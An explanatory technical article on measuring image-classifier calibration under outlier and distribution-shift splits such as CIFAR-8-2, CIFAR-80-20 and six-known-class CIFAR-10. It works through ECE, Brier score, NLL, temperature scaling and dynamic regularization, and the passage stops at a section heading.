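# Building outlier and distribution-shift splits of image benchmarks to test calibration

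## Calibration, and how a test split can challenge it

Calibration is the agreement between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. An image classifier takes a picture and returns one class from a fixed list, along with its confidence, expressed as a probability, that the class is correct. The classifier is calibrated if 80% of the predictions it makes at 80% confidence are correct, and the same holds at every other confidence level. Calibration matters whenever people act on the classifier's confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of automated diagnosis, where a human doctor should take over when the network's confidence is low. This arrangement fails if the network is often wrong at high confidence.

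Researchers measure calibration on benchmarks, which are public collections of labelled images with one part for training and another for testing. Both parts normally come from the same source, so the test images resemble the training images (in-distribution data). In use, a classifier will also encounter images unlike these, such as an object it has no class for, a blurred photograph, or a slide from a laboratory that uses a different stain. To test whether confidence still matches accuracy on such images, researchers modify the benchmarks. They remove classes, add outliers (images that belong to none of the classes the model should recognise), corrupt the images, keep wrong labels, or reserve one hospital's images for testing. Seven such constructions cover most of these possibilities. Most are made from CIFAR (small photographs), Food-101 (dishes), Camelyon17 (tissue slides) or subsets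 of ImageNet (a large photograph collection).

### Confidence and softmax

A neural network for K classes ends in K raw numbers, the logits z₁ to z_K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The resulting probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. The class with the largest probability is the prediction, and that probability is the confidence. For example, logits of 3, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the confidence is about 0.84.

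A softmax classifier has no output for "none of these". If a network trained only to classify cats, dogs and horses is given an image of a truck, its three probabilities still add up to 1. Confidence, meaning the highest class probability, therefore can't fall below 1/K for K classes, which is 0.1 with ten classes. Both facts cause problems when the test set contains outliers.

### Expected calibration error

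Nobody can check the match between confidence and accuracy at every exact value, because two predictions hardly ever share a confidence down to the last decimal. The expected calibration error (ECE) gets round this with bins. One sorts the n test predictions into intervals of confidence, often 15 of equal width. In each bin Bₘ one takes the share of right answers, acc(Bₘ), and the mean confidence, conf(Bₘ), and then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of images in it:

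ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions, 60 at a confidence of 0.9 and 40 at 0.6. If 48 of the first group are right, accuracy in that bin is 0.8 and the gap is 0.1. If 24 of the second group are right, accuracy is 0.6 and there is no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, or 6%. This classifier is overconfident, but an underconfident one could have the same ECE because the formula drops the sign of each gap.

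A low ECE also doesn't show that a model is useful. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a model can be perfectly calibrated while ignoring the image and always predicting the overall class frequencies. With ten equally common classes, it would give each class a probability of 0.1 and be right a tenth of the time.

### What bins and sample size do to ECE

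ECE is a rather noisy estimate. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated in a bin of 20 images, with a true accuracy of 0.8. By chance, the observed accuracy might be 0.75 in one sample and 0.9 in another, and its average gap from 0.8 is about 7 percentage points. ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so these random errors don't cancel out across bins. With 2,000 images in the bin, the average gap is only about 0.7 points.

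Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this effect by simulation. They took the distribution of confidences from a real network on CIFAR-10 (a ten-class set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs), generated right and wrong answers so that calibration was perfect by construction, and computed ECE with 15 equal-width bins on samples of 200. The scores were systematically well above zero. In a further simulation, they measured how large a miscalibration must be to distinguish it from chance. Detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 images, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 10% could be detected reliably. An ECE from a small set of outliers therefore calls for caution, since even two held-out classes of CIFAR-10 supply only 2,000 test images.

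Binning can also underestimate calibration error. Suppose 50 images have a confidence of 0.82 and an accuracy of 0.92, and another 50 have a confidence of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.78. Each group is off by 10 points, but in one shared bin the mean confidence and the accuracy are both 0.85. More bins would separate the groups but leave fewer images in each bin. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size, and that bins with equal numbers of images give less bias than bins of equal width. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 put most of their confidences close to 1, so nearly all images fall in the top bin when the bins have equal width.

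A newer paper, *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026), estimates calibration error without bins. It fits a function that corrects the model's probabilities, then measures how much the correction lowers a suitable loss on images not used in the fit. That drop is the estimate of calibration error. No correction can lower the expected loss by more than the true calibration error, so the estimate is too low on average, whereas binned ECE tends to be too high. Work on outlier and shift splits still mostly uses binned ECE, and small differences in it (a point or less, on a few thousand images) deserve little weight.

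### Brier score and negative log-likelihood

The other two common measures compare the probabilities with the label image by image. The Brier score uses the one-hot label, a list with 1 for the right class and 0 for all the others, and takes the squared distance:

Brier = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)²

averaged over the test images. For the probabilities 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 it comes to about 0.04 if the top class is right and 1.50 if the second class is. The worst possible value is 2. Ovadia and colleagues divide the sum by the number of classes, which makes every score ten times smaller on CIFAR-10. Han, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Learning*, a study of training methods for calibration on several of these splits, report values above 1 on an eight-class task, so they must be adding without dividing. Brier scores from different papers are therefore not comparable until one has checked the formula.

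Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the mean of −log p(right class). In the same example it is 0.17 if the top class is right and 2.17 if the second class is. It has no upper limit. A probability of 0.001 for the right class gives 6.9, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. NLL is also the cross-entropy loss used in standard training, and Guo and colleagues use this to explain why modern networks tend to be overconfident. Once a large network classifies nearly all of its training images correctly, it can lower the loss further only by raising its confidence on them, and it then also becomes more confident on test images that it gets wrong.

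Both measures are proper scoring rules, which means that a model gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities. The blind model that always returns class frequencies does badly on both. However, both measures combine calibration with accuracy. A classifier that loses accuracy on harder images will get a worse Brier score there even if its confidence falls to match, so a worse Brier score on shifted data does not by itself show worse calibration.

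### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, the standard fix for miscalibration, is applied after training. It divides all the logits by one positive number T before the softmax. With T = 2, the logits 3, 1 and 0 become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence drops from 0.84 to 0.63. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. One picks T by minimising NLL on a calibration set of labelled images kept out of training.

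Temperature scaling works well for a method with a single parameter. Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.5% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, the hundred-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, and 1.3% after temperature scaling. The method also makes comparisons between models fairer. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses it to remove each model's general over- or underconfidence, which can otherwise hide trends between model families.

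Guo and colleagues assume, however, that the calibration set and the test set come from the same distribution. The T that suits clean photographs may not suit blurred ones, and Ovadia and colleagues found that ECE after temperature scaling rises markedly as the test images move away from the calibration images. The splits matter mainly because good calibration on ordinary test data after temperature scaling is little evidence of good calibration on shifted data.

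### Four changes, and where they enter

At least four different changes are loosely called "distribution shift" or are closely related to it, and they disrupt calibration in different ways.

An image can belong to a *new class*, one outside the model's list. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) call this semantic shift in their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* and hold that the model should make no prediction. Any confidence in a known class is then misplaced. The outliers can come from a held-out class of the same dataset or from a different dataset (external outliers).

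Under *changed appearance*, or covariate shift, the images look different, but the classes stay the same and the labels remain valid. Accuracy usually falls, so the model's confidence must also fall for it to stay calibrated.

Wrong labels in the training data train the network to be fully certain of false answers, and those in the test data distort the measurement of calibration. If a tenth of the test labels are wrong, a classifier that recognises every object correctly will score only 90% accuracy, and a well-founded confidence of 0.99 will look 9 points too high.

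Class frequencies can change even when the images in each class look the same as before. Suppose a network learned from equal numbers of cancerous and healthy slides, and a certain pattern is four times as common in cancerous tissue as in healthy tissue. The correct probability of cancer given that pattern is then 0.8. In a clinic where only one slide in ten is cancerous, the correct probability is (4 × 0.1) / (4 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9), or about 0.31, but the network still gives 0.8. Some papers call this change in frequencies "label shift", while Yang and colleagues use that term for new classes.

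Each of the four can enter when the network trains, when someone fits the temperature, or when the test takes place.

| Change | At training | At calibration | At test |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | CIFAR-8-2, CIFAR-80-20 | External outliers, if someone adds them to the calibration set | CIFAR-8-2, CIFAR-80-20; CIFAR-10 with six known classes; external and artificial outliers |
| Changed appearance | Food-101 (intense colours); Camelyon17 (three hospitals) | Camelyon17 (a fourth hospital) | CIFAR-10-C; Camelyon17 (a fifth hospital); ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds |
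| Wrong labels | Food-101; CIFAR-8-2, CIFAR-80-20 | Food-101, if the calibration images come from its noisy part | CIFAR-8-2, CIFAR-80-20 |
| Changed class frequencies | None of the seven; for instance, extra cancer slides in training | None of the seven; for instance, equal numbers of each class | None of the seven; for instance, a clinic where cancer is rare |

Several constructions fill more than one cell. CIFAR-8-2 and CIFAR-80-20 remove some classes and give their images random labels from the remaining classes. They therefore combine new classes with wrong labels, and a network that does well on them has already been trained on outliers of the same kind. Camelyon17 uses images from different hospitals at each stage. Food-101 has flaws in its training images, but people have checked its test images by hand.

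The middle column is easy to overlook, but two studies with the same network and the same test images can report different ECEs because their calibration sets differ. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) added a small number of texture photographs, unrelated to the task, to the calibration set. For single networks, this was the most effective way they found to improve calibration under shift, though better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on in-distribution data. The bottom row is empty because none of the seven constructions is designed to change class frequencies. Roschewitz and colleagues include such changes, in chest X-rays and retinal images among others, but the scanner and population change too, so the effect of class frequencies is hard to isolate.

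### Scoring an image whose right answer is unclear

Computing ECE requires knowing whether each prediction is correct. This is clear for a blurred photograph of a cat, but for an outlier or a photograph with its object cut out, researchers have to decide what counts as correct, and they have settled on four conventions.

One option is to give each outlier image a random label, as Han and colleagues do with the removed classes of CIFAR-8-2 and CIFAR-80-20. If the labels are uniformly random over K classes, any prediction is right with probability 1/K, so accuracy on the outliers is close to 12.5% with eight classes whatever the network does. Han and colleagues therefore leave out accuracy when they report on the outliers alone. The ideal prediction spreads the probability evenly over the classes. Since confidence never falls below 1/K, ECE on the outliers alone equals the mean confidence minus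 1/K, apart from sampling noise. The Brier score, summed over the classes, cannot on average go below 1 − 1/K, or 0.875 for eight classes, so a score that would be very poor on ordinary test images can be close to the best possible here.

Another convention counts every known-class prediction on an outlier as wrong. Accuracy is then zero, and ECE on the outliers alone equals the mean confidence. An ordinary softmax classifier cannot reach zero ECE under this rule, because its confidence is always at least 1/K, where K is the number of known classes. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration for Open-Set Recognition* (2022), which splits CIFAR-10 into six known and four unknown classes, deals with this floor by adding an "unknown" class before computing ECE. The probability of "unknown" is the product of (1 − pₖ) over the known classes. If the network gives one class 0.9 and the other five 0.02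 each, the product is about 0.09. If it gives all six classes 1/6, the product is about 0.33, which is larger than any of the six, so the prediction becomes "unknown". An even spread of probability on an outlier now counts as a correct rejection, even though the network itself has not changed.

A split can also keep the original labels, which is plainly right for blur or a new stain. This is more debatable in ImageNet-9, which has nine groups of ImageNet classes with altered backgrounds. Han and colleagues use one variant that removes the object but keeps its label. If a network can guess the class from the background alone 40% of the time, a confidence of 0.4 is perfectly calibrated under this convention. Someone who thinks a picture without a dog should never count as a dog would call the same confidence 40 points too high.

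The last option is to leave outliers out of ECE. Ovadia and colleagues do this because fully unfamiliar inputs have no true label. They instead plot the distributions of confidence and entropy on such inputs. Entropy, −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, is highest when the probabilities are all equal. More often, researchers treat the problem as detection and test whether a score, typically the confidence, separates in-distribution images from outliers. They set a threshold and accept every image that scores above it as in-distribution. The true positive rate is the share of in-distribution images above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of outliers above it.

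AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the chance that a random in-distribution image scores higher than a random outlier, with ties counting half. An uninformative score gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate (FPR95) uses only the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, and lower values are better. If 400 of 1,000 outliers also score above that threshold, FPR95 is 40%.

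AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores, so neither measures calibration. If a network gave every in-distribution image a confidence of 0.9 and every outlier 0.8, AUROC would be 1 and FPR95 would be 0, but the network would still be 80% confident about objects it has no class for. Yang and colleagues also distinguish detection from calibration, noting that detection methods may scale the scores with a far larger temperature than calibration would require, after which the scores may no longer make sense as probabilities. Han and colleagues use the name FPR95 for a different measure, in which the positives are the network's correct predictions and the negatives are its mistakes. Their figures show how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so they cannot be compared with FPR95 figures for outlier detection.

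## CIFAR-8-2 and CIFAR-80-20: outliers from relabelled classes

CIFAR-8-2 turns two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes into outliers while keeping their images in the dataset. Han and colleagues choose eight classes at random and leave their images and labels unchanged. They give each image from the other two classes a random label from those eight. If dogs are one of the relabelled classes, one dog photograph may be labelled "ship" and another "frog". CIFAR-80-20 is built the same way from CIFAR-100, with 80 classes left unchanged and the images from the other 20 relabelled at random.

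All classes in these datasets are equally large, so outliers make up 20% of the images. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so each of the eight labels in CIFAR-8-2 covers 5,000 correctly labelled images and about 1,250 outliers. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so each label in CIFAR-80-20 covers 500 correctly labelled images and about 125 outliers. Each test set contains 8,000 images of known classes and 2,000 outliers, and the outliers form the hard set.

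Outliers thus appear in both the training and test sets. During training, a network can either memorise their false labels or learn that nothing in these images predicts the label. At test time, it should assign low confidence to new images of the same kind.

### Dynamic regularization

Han and colleagues use the two splits to test their training method, dynamic regularization. Standard training raises the probability of the given label on every image, including the outliers. Dynamic regularization makes an exception for images that look like outliers. At each step, it ranks the images in the batch by cross-entropy loss. For the fraction η with the highest losses, it ignores the label and pushes the predicted probabilities towards the uniform distribution, which gives each of the K classes 1/K. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from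 another, multiplied by a strength β. All other images in the batch get the usual cross-entropy loss. With η = 0.2, a batch of 100 and eight classes, the method pushes the predictions for the 20 highest-loss images towards 0.125 per class. It ranks the images again at every step, so an image that is only occasionally in the top fifth still gets mostly ordinary training.

The ranking works because networks tend to fit clean and simple images first and memorise wrong labels later. *Foster Adaptivity and Balance in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also relies on this pattern. Early in training, an image of a dog labelled "ship" has a high loss. If the method starts pushing the network's prediction for that image towards uniform then, the network has less chance to memorise the label.

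### What the hard set measures

With random labels, ECE on the hard set is the mean confidence minus 1/K, where 1/K is 12.5% for eight classes and 1.25% for eighty. The choice of bins does not matter, because every bin has an accuracy of 1/K, apart from chance variation, and confidence is never below 1/K. Adding 1/K to a published ECE therefore gives the mean confidence. On CIFAR-8-2, Han and colleagues report an ECE of 55.69% for standard training and 10.24% for dynamic regularization, so the mean confidence on outliers must have been about 68% and 23%. With 2,000 random labels, the observed accuracy typically differs from 12.5% by 0.7 points, so these two estimates are uncertain by about as much.

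The other two scores reduce to something similar. Averaged over the random labels, they are

Brier = (1 − 1/K) + Σₖ (pₖ − 1/K)²

NLL = ln K + (1/K) Σₖ ln(1 / (K pₖ))

In each formula, the first term is the lowest possible score, and the second is zero only if all classes get the same probability. The lowest possible scores are 0.875 and ln 8 (about 2.08) for eight classes, and 0.9875 and about 4.38 for eighty. All three scores therefore measure only how far the predictions are from uniform. The next table gives the reported values for four training methods, with the implied mean confidence. The NLL values are adjusted for a factor of ten in the published figures.

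| Split | Training | ECE | Implied mean confidence | Brier | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-8-2 | Standard | 55.7% | 68% | 1.36 | 6.77 |
| CIFAR-8-2 | Label smoothing | 36.3% | 49% | 1.11 | 2.76 |
| CIFAR-8-2 | High-loss images dropped | 74.6% | 87% | 1.57 | 7.91 |
| CIFAR-8-2 | Dynamic regularization | 10.2% | 23% | 0.93 | 2.34 |
| CIFAR-8-2 | *Uniform predictions* | 0% | 12.5% | 0.875 | 2.08 |
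| CIFAR-80-20 | Standard | 64.3% | 66% | 1.51 | 10.69 |
| CIFAR-80-20 | Label smoothing | 29.7% | 31% | 1.16 | 5.49 |
| CIFAR-80-20 | High-loss images dropped | 65.1% | 66% | 1.52 | 9.66 |
| CIFAR-80-20 | Dynamic regularization | 15.4% | 17% | 1.09 | 5.00 |
| CIFAR-80-20 | *Uniform predictions* | 0% | 1.25% | 0.9875 | 4.38 |

Label smoothing sets the training target for the given class somewhat below 1 and spreads the rest of the probability evenly over all classes. This lowers confidence on every image, so the method also does fairly well here.

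Dropping the high-loss images is a control experiment that selects the same images as dynamic regularization but leaves them out of the training step. On CIFAR-8-2, this gave the highest confidence on outliers of the nine methods compared. A likely reason is that a network with no training target for dogs assigns them to the nearest class it has learned. In *Unlocking the Power of Open Set* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a network trained on 80% of the CIFAR-10 classes, with dogs held out, labelled nearly all the dogs as cats. Keeping false labels away from a network therefore does little to lower its confidence on outliers, and the low confidence under dynamic regularization comes from the uniform target.

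The figures for standard training on CIFAR-8-2 are imprecise. They are means over three runs, and the ECE of 55.69% has a standard deviation of 23 points. Inverse focal loss, which gives more weight to images the network already classifies confidently, reached 14.0% with a standard deviation of 4 points, so dynamic regularization has only a small lead over it. The CIFAR-80-20 result is more reliable, because the standard deviations for standard training and dynamic regularization are below one point and the next best method, label smoothing, is 14 points behind dynamic regularization.

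Augmentation, the random alteration of training images, also has a large effect. The figures so far come from training with simple crops and flips, and when Han and colleagues switched to stronger augmentation, the hard-set ECE of standard training on CIFAR-8-2 fell from 55.7% to 26.4%, so mean confidence fell from 68% to 39%. Images are probably harder to memorise when they look different each time. Dynamic regularization improved only slightly on CIFAR-8-2, to 8.8%, and got worse on CIFAR-80-20, where its ECE rose from 15.4% to 20.6%. Much of its advantage over standard training therefore depends on how the baseline was set up.

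### Reading the full test set

The blind classifier, which gives equally common classes equal probabilities, would beat every method on the hard set and have an ECE close to zero on the full test set. So the hard-set scores mean little without evidence that the network can still recognise the known classes.

Accuracy on the known classes can be estimated from accuracy on the full test set by allowing for the outliers. On CIFAR-8-2, a perfect classifier gets all the known-class images right and, by chance, an eighth of the outliers, so its accuracy is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 12.5% = 82.5%. For CIFAR-80-20 the ceiling is 80.25%. Standard training reached 77.86% on CIFAR-8-2. Subtracting the 2.5 points due to lucky guesses and dividing by 0.8 gives about 94.2% on the known classes. Dynamic regularization reached 78.39%, or about 94.9% on the known classes. On CIFAR-80-20 the same calculation gives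 about 75.7% for standard training and 78.1% for dynamic regularization, so the low confidence on outliers did not reduce accuracy.

The Brier score is an average over images, so it can be split in the same way. On the full CIFAR-8-2 test set it was 0.352 for standard training and 0.259 for dynamic regularization, a difference of 0.094. The outliers, which are a fifth of the images, account for 0.2 × (1.364 − 0.934), or 0.086, of that difference. This is more than nine tenths of the improvement, so calibration on the known classes may hardly have changed.

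ECE can't be split this way because known-class images and outliers share bins, where their errors can cancel. Suppose 100 images have a confidence of 0.7, and 20 of them are outliers. If the network gets 68 of the 80 known-class images right, it is underconfident on them by 15 points. It will get two or three of the outliers right by chance, so it is overconfident on those by 55 to 60 points. Accuracy across the whole bin is still about 0.7, so the bin adds almost nothing to ECE.

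On CIFAR-80-20, label smoothing had a lower ECE than dynamic regularization on the full test set, 8.3% against 9.5%, although its ECE on the outliers was almost twice as high. Some of its advantage on the full set may arise because calibration errors on the outliers and on the other images cancel when the two groups are pooled. Someone who only needs the right error rate among all predictions made at 70% confidence can accept this, but a person deciding what to do about a single image would want the network to distinguish outliers from other images.

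### Outliers that the network has already seen

The test outliers come from the same two classes as the training outliers. If dogs are one of these classes, the network trains on 5,000 dogs with evenly scattered labels before it is tested on another 1,000. A network that grouped the dogs together and learned the distribution of their labels from the training data would therefore be calibrated on new dogs without any special method.

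Standard training does not find this solution because a large network can memorise the false label of each image. Wei, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise*, added outliers from a separate collection to the CIFAR-10 training set. Because a deep network easily memorises a finite set of outliers with fixed random labels, they drew new random labels for the outliers in every epoch (one pass through the training data). Memorising the labels then no longer helps, and the network makes less confident predictions on outliers. Averaged over the draws, its loss on an outlier is exactly the NLL measured on the hard set of CIFAR-8-2.

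Dynamic regularization trains towards much the same target in a different way. Its penalty is also lowest at the uniform prediction, so if it selects the right images, the network learns from dogs to make the kind of prediction that scores well on other dogs in the test. A good score shows that the network has avoided memorising and that what it learned generalises to new images of the same classes. It is weak evidence of how the network would handle a kind of object it has never seen. A stricter version of CIFAR-8-2 could use one removed class for the training outliers and the other for the test outliers. The six-class split of CIFAR-10 is stricter still, because it keeps its four unknown classes out of training entirely.

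The difficulty of the split must also depend on which two classes are randomly removed. CIFAR-10 has 45 possible pairs, and Han and colleagues do not say which classes they removed in their description of the dataset. If dogs are removed and cats remain, the outliers closely resemble a remaining class, whereas frogs do not closely resemble any other class. Wan and colleagues found a similar difference on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their network consistently assigned held-out sevens to class 2 but spread held-out threes over several classes.

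In CIFAR-80-20, almost every removed class has close relatives among the known ones, because the hundred classes come in twenty groups of five. If the random choice removes maples, some of the oaks, pines, palms and willows will very probably remain. Because the outliers are labelled at random, the only calibrated prediction for a maple is uniform over all 80 classes. A network that spread its probability over the remaining trees would describe the picture more sensibly but score worse on the hard set.

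### Setting the outlier share, and a theorem about something else

Dynamic regularization needs a value for η, the share of images to treat as outliers. Han and colleagues varied η on both splits and found that most measures were best at 0.2, the true share. Somewhat larger values did little harm, and results changed little once the regularization strength β exceeded 1. The method is therefore fairly robust to these settings, but the splits suit it unusually well because their outliers form a distinct group of known size with random labels. In most training sets, difficulty varies gradually between images, and the right share to treat as outliers is unknown.

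Even with the right η, the method sometimes picks out the wrong images. A random batch of 100 contains 20 outliers on average, with a standard deviation of 4. If a batch has only 15, the method must push the predictions for at least five ordinary images towards uniform. Judging by the accuracy figures, this does no visible damage on CIFAR-8-2.

Another weakness of the comparison with other methods is that Han and colleagues tuned every method's settings for accuracy on validation images. The strength of label smoothing, for example, can greatly affect confidence while barely changing accuracy, so a baseline may have ended up with a setting that is poor for calibration. They also compare only training methods, treating temperature scaling as a separate line of research. Using one temperature for all images could have reduced confidence on outliers, though it would also have reduced confidence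 on the known classes.

The paper also gives a theorem stating that dynamic regularization has a smaller calibration error than label smoothing. The theorem assumes two classes of images, represented as vectors normally distributed around a point w* for one class and −w* for the other. A share η of the training data are "outliers", but these come from the same two distributions with their labels swapped, not from a third class.

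This changes the kind of error that the theorem is about. Swapped labels make the baseline's fitted weights too small, by a factor of (1 − ε)(1 − 2η), where ε is the strength of label smoothing. Smaller weights mean lower confidence. For a stated confidence p above one half, the proof gives the true probability of being right as

σ( σ⁻¹(p) / ((1 − ε)(1 − 2η)) )

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). For dynamic regularization, 1 − η takes the place of the product (1 − ε)(1 − 2η). With a fifth of the labels swapped and no smoothing, predictions that the baseline makes at 80% are right 91% of the time, and those of dynamic regularization 85% of the time. Both are underconfident, and dynamic regularization is less so. On the hard set of CIFAR-8-2, the trouble is overconfidence on images that belong to no known class. The theorem also assumes that training starts close to the correct weights, so that the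 method finds almost all the swapped labels.

The two kinds of wrong label call for opposite behaviour at test time. A good classifier should recognise cats with high confidence even if some training cats were labelled "dog", but it should give low confidence to pictures from a removed class. The two kinds may still be hard to tell apart during training. In *Robust Inference via Generative Classifiers for Handling Noisy Labels*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2019) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the labels replaced at random. In the network's internal representation, correctly labelled images of a class formed clusters, while mislabelled ones lay scattered outside them like outliers. A method that finds one kind of wrong label may well find the other.

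### The precedent in research on noisy labels

CIFAR-8-2 adapts an idea from research on training with wrong labels. It relies on a distinction that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2018) drew in *Iterative Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels*. A closed-set noisy label is a wrong label on an image whose true class is in the list of classes, such as a cat labelled "dog", while an open-set noisy label is on an image whose true class is missing from the list. Earlier methods tried to correct wrong labels, which cannot work for open-set noise because the list contains no correct label.

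Wang and colleagues replaced up to about 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images with outliers, keeping the labels and the number of images per class unchanged. Some outliers came from other datasets, including CIFAR-100 and a set of house numbers, and excluded anything from the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Others were CIFAR-10 images damaged beyond recognition, for instance by painting three quarters of the image black or white. They measured accuracy on the ordinary, clean test set.

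*Jo-SRC* (2021) took its outliers from the same dataset as its known classes. Its benchmark CIFAR80N-O, which other papers call CIFAR80N, treats the last 20 classes of CIFAR-100 as outliers. It also corrupts a share n of the labels in the other 80 classes, so the total share of wrong labels is 0.2 + 0.8n. With n = 0.2, 36% of the training labels are wrong. With n = 0, this is essentially the training set of CIFAR-80-20, apart from the choice of classes. The last 20 classes run alphabetically from squirrel to worm and include tiger and willow, which have relatives among the known classes. Using a fixed list lets different papers test on the same outliers, though it doesn't make those outliers any more typical.

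The training method in *Jo-SRC* also resembles dynamic regularization, which came later. It first sets aside images whose predictions fit their labels badly. It then shows the network two randomly altered versions of each, and treats the image as an outlier if the two predicted classes differ. Each such image gets a nearly uniform target, which with 80 classes gives no class more than about 1.4%. At n = 0.2, adding these images with their new targets raised test accuracy from 61.3% to 63.1%. But by the end of training, only 54% of the images that the method treated as outliers really were outliers, so almost half of the nearly uniform targets went to images of known classes.

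*Open set label noise learning with robust sample selection and margin-guided module* (Zhao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) and *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) still report accuracy on the benchmark. Han and colleagues also leave the outliers in the test set and measure the network's confidence on them. A method that improves accuracy can do badly on this test. For example, Wan and colleagues found that accuracy on the known classes improves when outliers are added to the training set under the known class they most resemble, such as dogs as cats. But a network that had learned to call dogs cats with high confidence would do very badly on the hard set of CIFAR-8-2.

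### How close the split is to real data

Wang and colleagues explain that outliers get into training data when someone builds a dataset by searching the web for a class name and labelling every result with it. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a search for "cat" that also returns leopards and Pallas's cats. Web-Aircraft, Web-Bird and Web-Car, three datasets of web photographs for telling apart aircraft types, bird species and car models, contain both outliers and images that belong to a different class in the same dataset. Zhao and colleagues put the share of wrong labels above 25%, but nobody has checked the labels image by image, so the share of outliers is unknown.

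In CIFAR-8-2 and CIFAR-80-20, exactly 20% of the images are outliers and their labels are random by construction, so one can calculate the best possible accuracy, Brier score and NLL and see how far each method falls short. The outliers also come from the same source as the other images, with the same size and processing, so a network cannot give them low confidence merely because they are sharper or have a different format, as it might with images from another dataset.

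The uniform labels are the least realistic part of this setup. Search engines and human annotators tend to confuse similar classes, so a leopard is far more likely to be labelled "cat" than "ship". If 60% of the leopards in a web collection have the label "cat", a network that predicts "cat" for leopards with a confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated against those labels. Pushing its predictions towards uniform would make its calibration worse.

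## CIFAR-10 with six known and four unknown classes

An older and stricter construction than CIFAR-8-2 keeps the outlier classes out of training. Researchers pick six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes at random, train a classifier on only those six, and test it on all ten. In this task, called open-set recognition, the classifier must correctly label images from the six known classes and reject images from the other four.

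The six known classes supply 30,000 training images. The test set has 6,000 images of known classes and 4,000 outliers, so outliers make up 40% of it. There are 210 ways to choose six classes out of ten, and researchers usually run the experiment on five of these splits and average the results.

### Variants and openness

Some papers fix the known and unknown classes instead of drawing them at random. *OpenMatch* (Saito, Kim and Saenko, 2021) treats the six animal classes as known and the four vehicle classes as unknown. *Open Horizons* (2025) treats the first six classes in the dataset's alphabetical order (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer and dog) as known.

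CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 use four vehicle classes from CIFAR-10 as known classes and take 10 or 50 unknown classes from CIFAR-100. Esmaeilpour, Shu and Liu (2022) say in *Open-Set Recognition via Augmentation-Based Similarity Learning* that the unknown classes are all animals, but Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) include the bicycle among their examples of unknown classes in *Open-Set Recognition*. A bicycle is much more similar to a car than a bee is, so the class list is worth checking before comparing results.

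Saito and colleagues also split CIFAR-100 by its twenty groups of related classes. They make all the classes in a group either known or unknown, which gives 80 known and 20 unknown classes, or 55 known and 45 unknown. This keeps related classes such as maples and oaks together, whereas CIFAR-80-20 may treat maples as outliers and oaks as known. Saito and colleagues' method, however, trains on unlabelled images that include the unknown classes. On CIFAR-10, with 100 labelled images per animal class, it separated vehicles from animals with an AUROC of 0.997. A network trained on all the labelled animal images, and no vehicles, reached 0.894. The two methods differ in other ways too, but only the 0.894 result belongs in a comparison of classifiers trained without images of the unknown classes.

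The traditional measure of how hard such a split is, openness, depends only on the number of classes. Esmaeilpour and colleagues define it as

openness = 1 − √( 2 N_train / (N_test + N_target) )

where N_train is the number of classes in training, N_target the number of known classes to recognise at test time, and N_test the number of all classes at test time, known and unknown. For the six-class split, N_train and N_target are both 6 and N_test is 10, so openness is 1 − √(12/16), or about 13.4%. It is zero when there are no unknown classes. The definition needs checking whenever a paper quotes a value, because leaving out N_target and taking 1 − √(N_train / N_test) would give 22.5% for the same split.

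With K known and U unknown classes, the formula simplifies to 1 − 1/√(1 + U/(2K)), so only the ratio of unknown to known classes matters. Esmaeilpour and colleagues accordingly describe CIFAR+50 as harder than CIFAR+10. The AUROC values from Vaze and colleagues allow a check across all three splits:

| Split | Known / unknown classes | Openness | Earlier baseline | Improved training, confidence as score | Improved training, largest logit as score |
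|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 / 4 | 13.4% | 0.677 | 0.901 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 / 10 | 33.3% | 0.816 | 0.956 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 / 50 | 62.9% | 0.805 | 0.940 | 0.965 |

The split with the lowest openness is the hardest in every column, because telling some animals from other animals is harder than telling animals from vehicles. Going from 10 to 50 unknown classes lowers the score by less than two points. Going from CIFAR+10 to the six-class split lowers it several times as much on the earlier baseline and more than twice as much after improved training, even though the six-class split has fewer unknown classes.

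### The draw of classes

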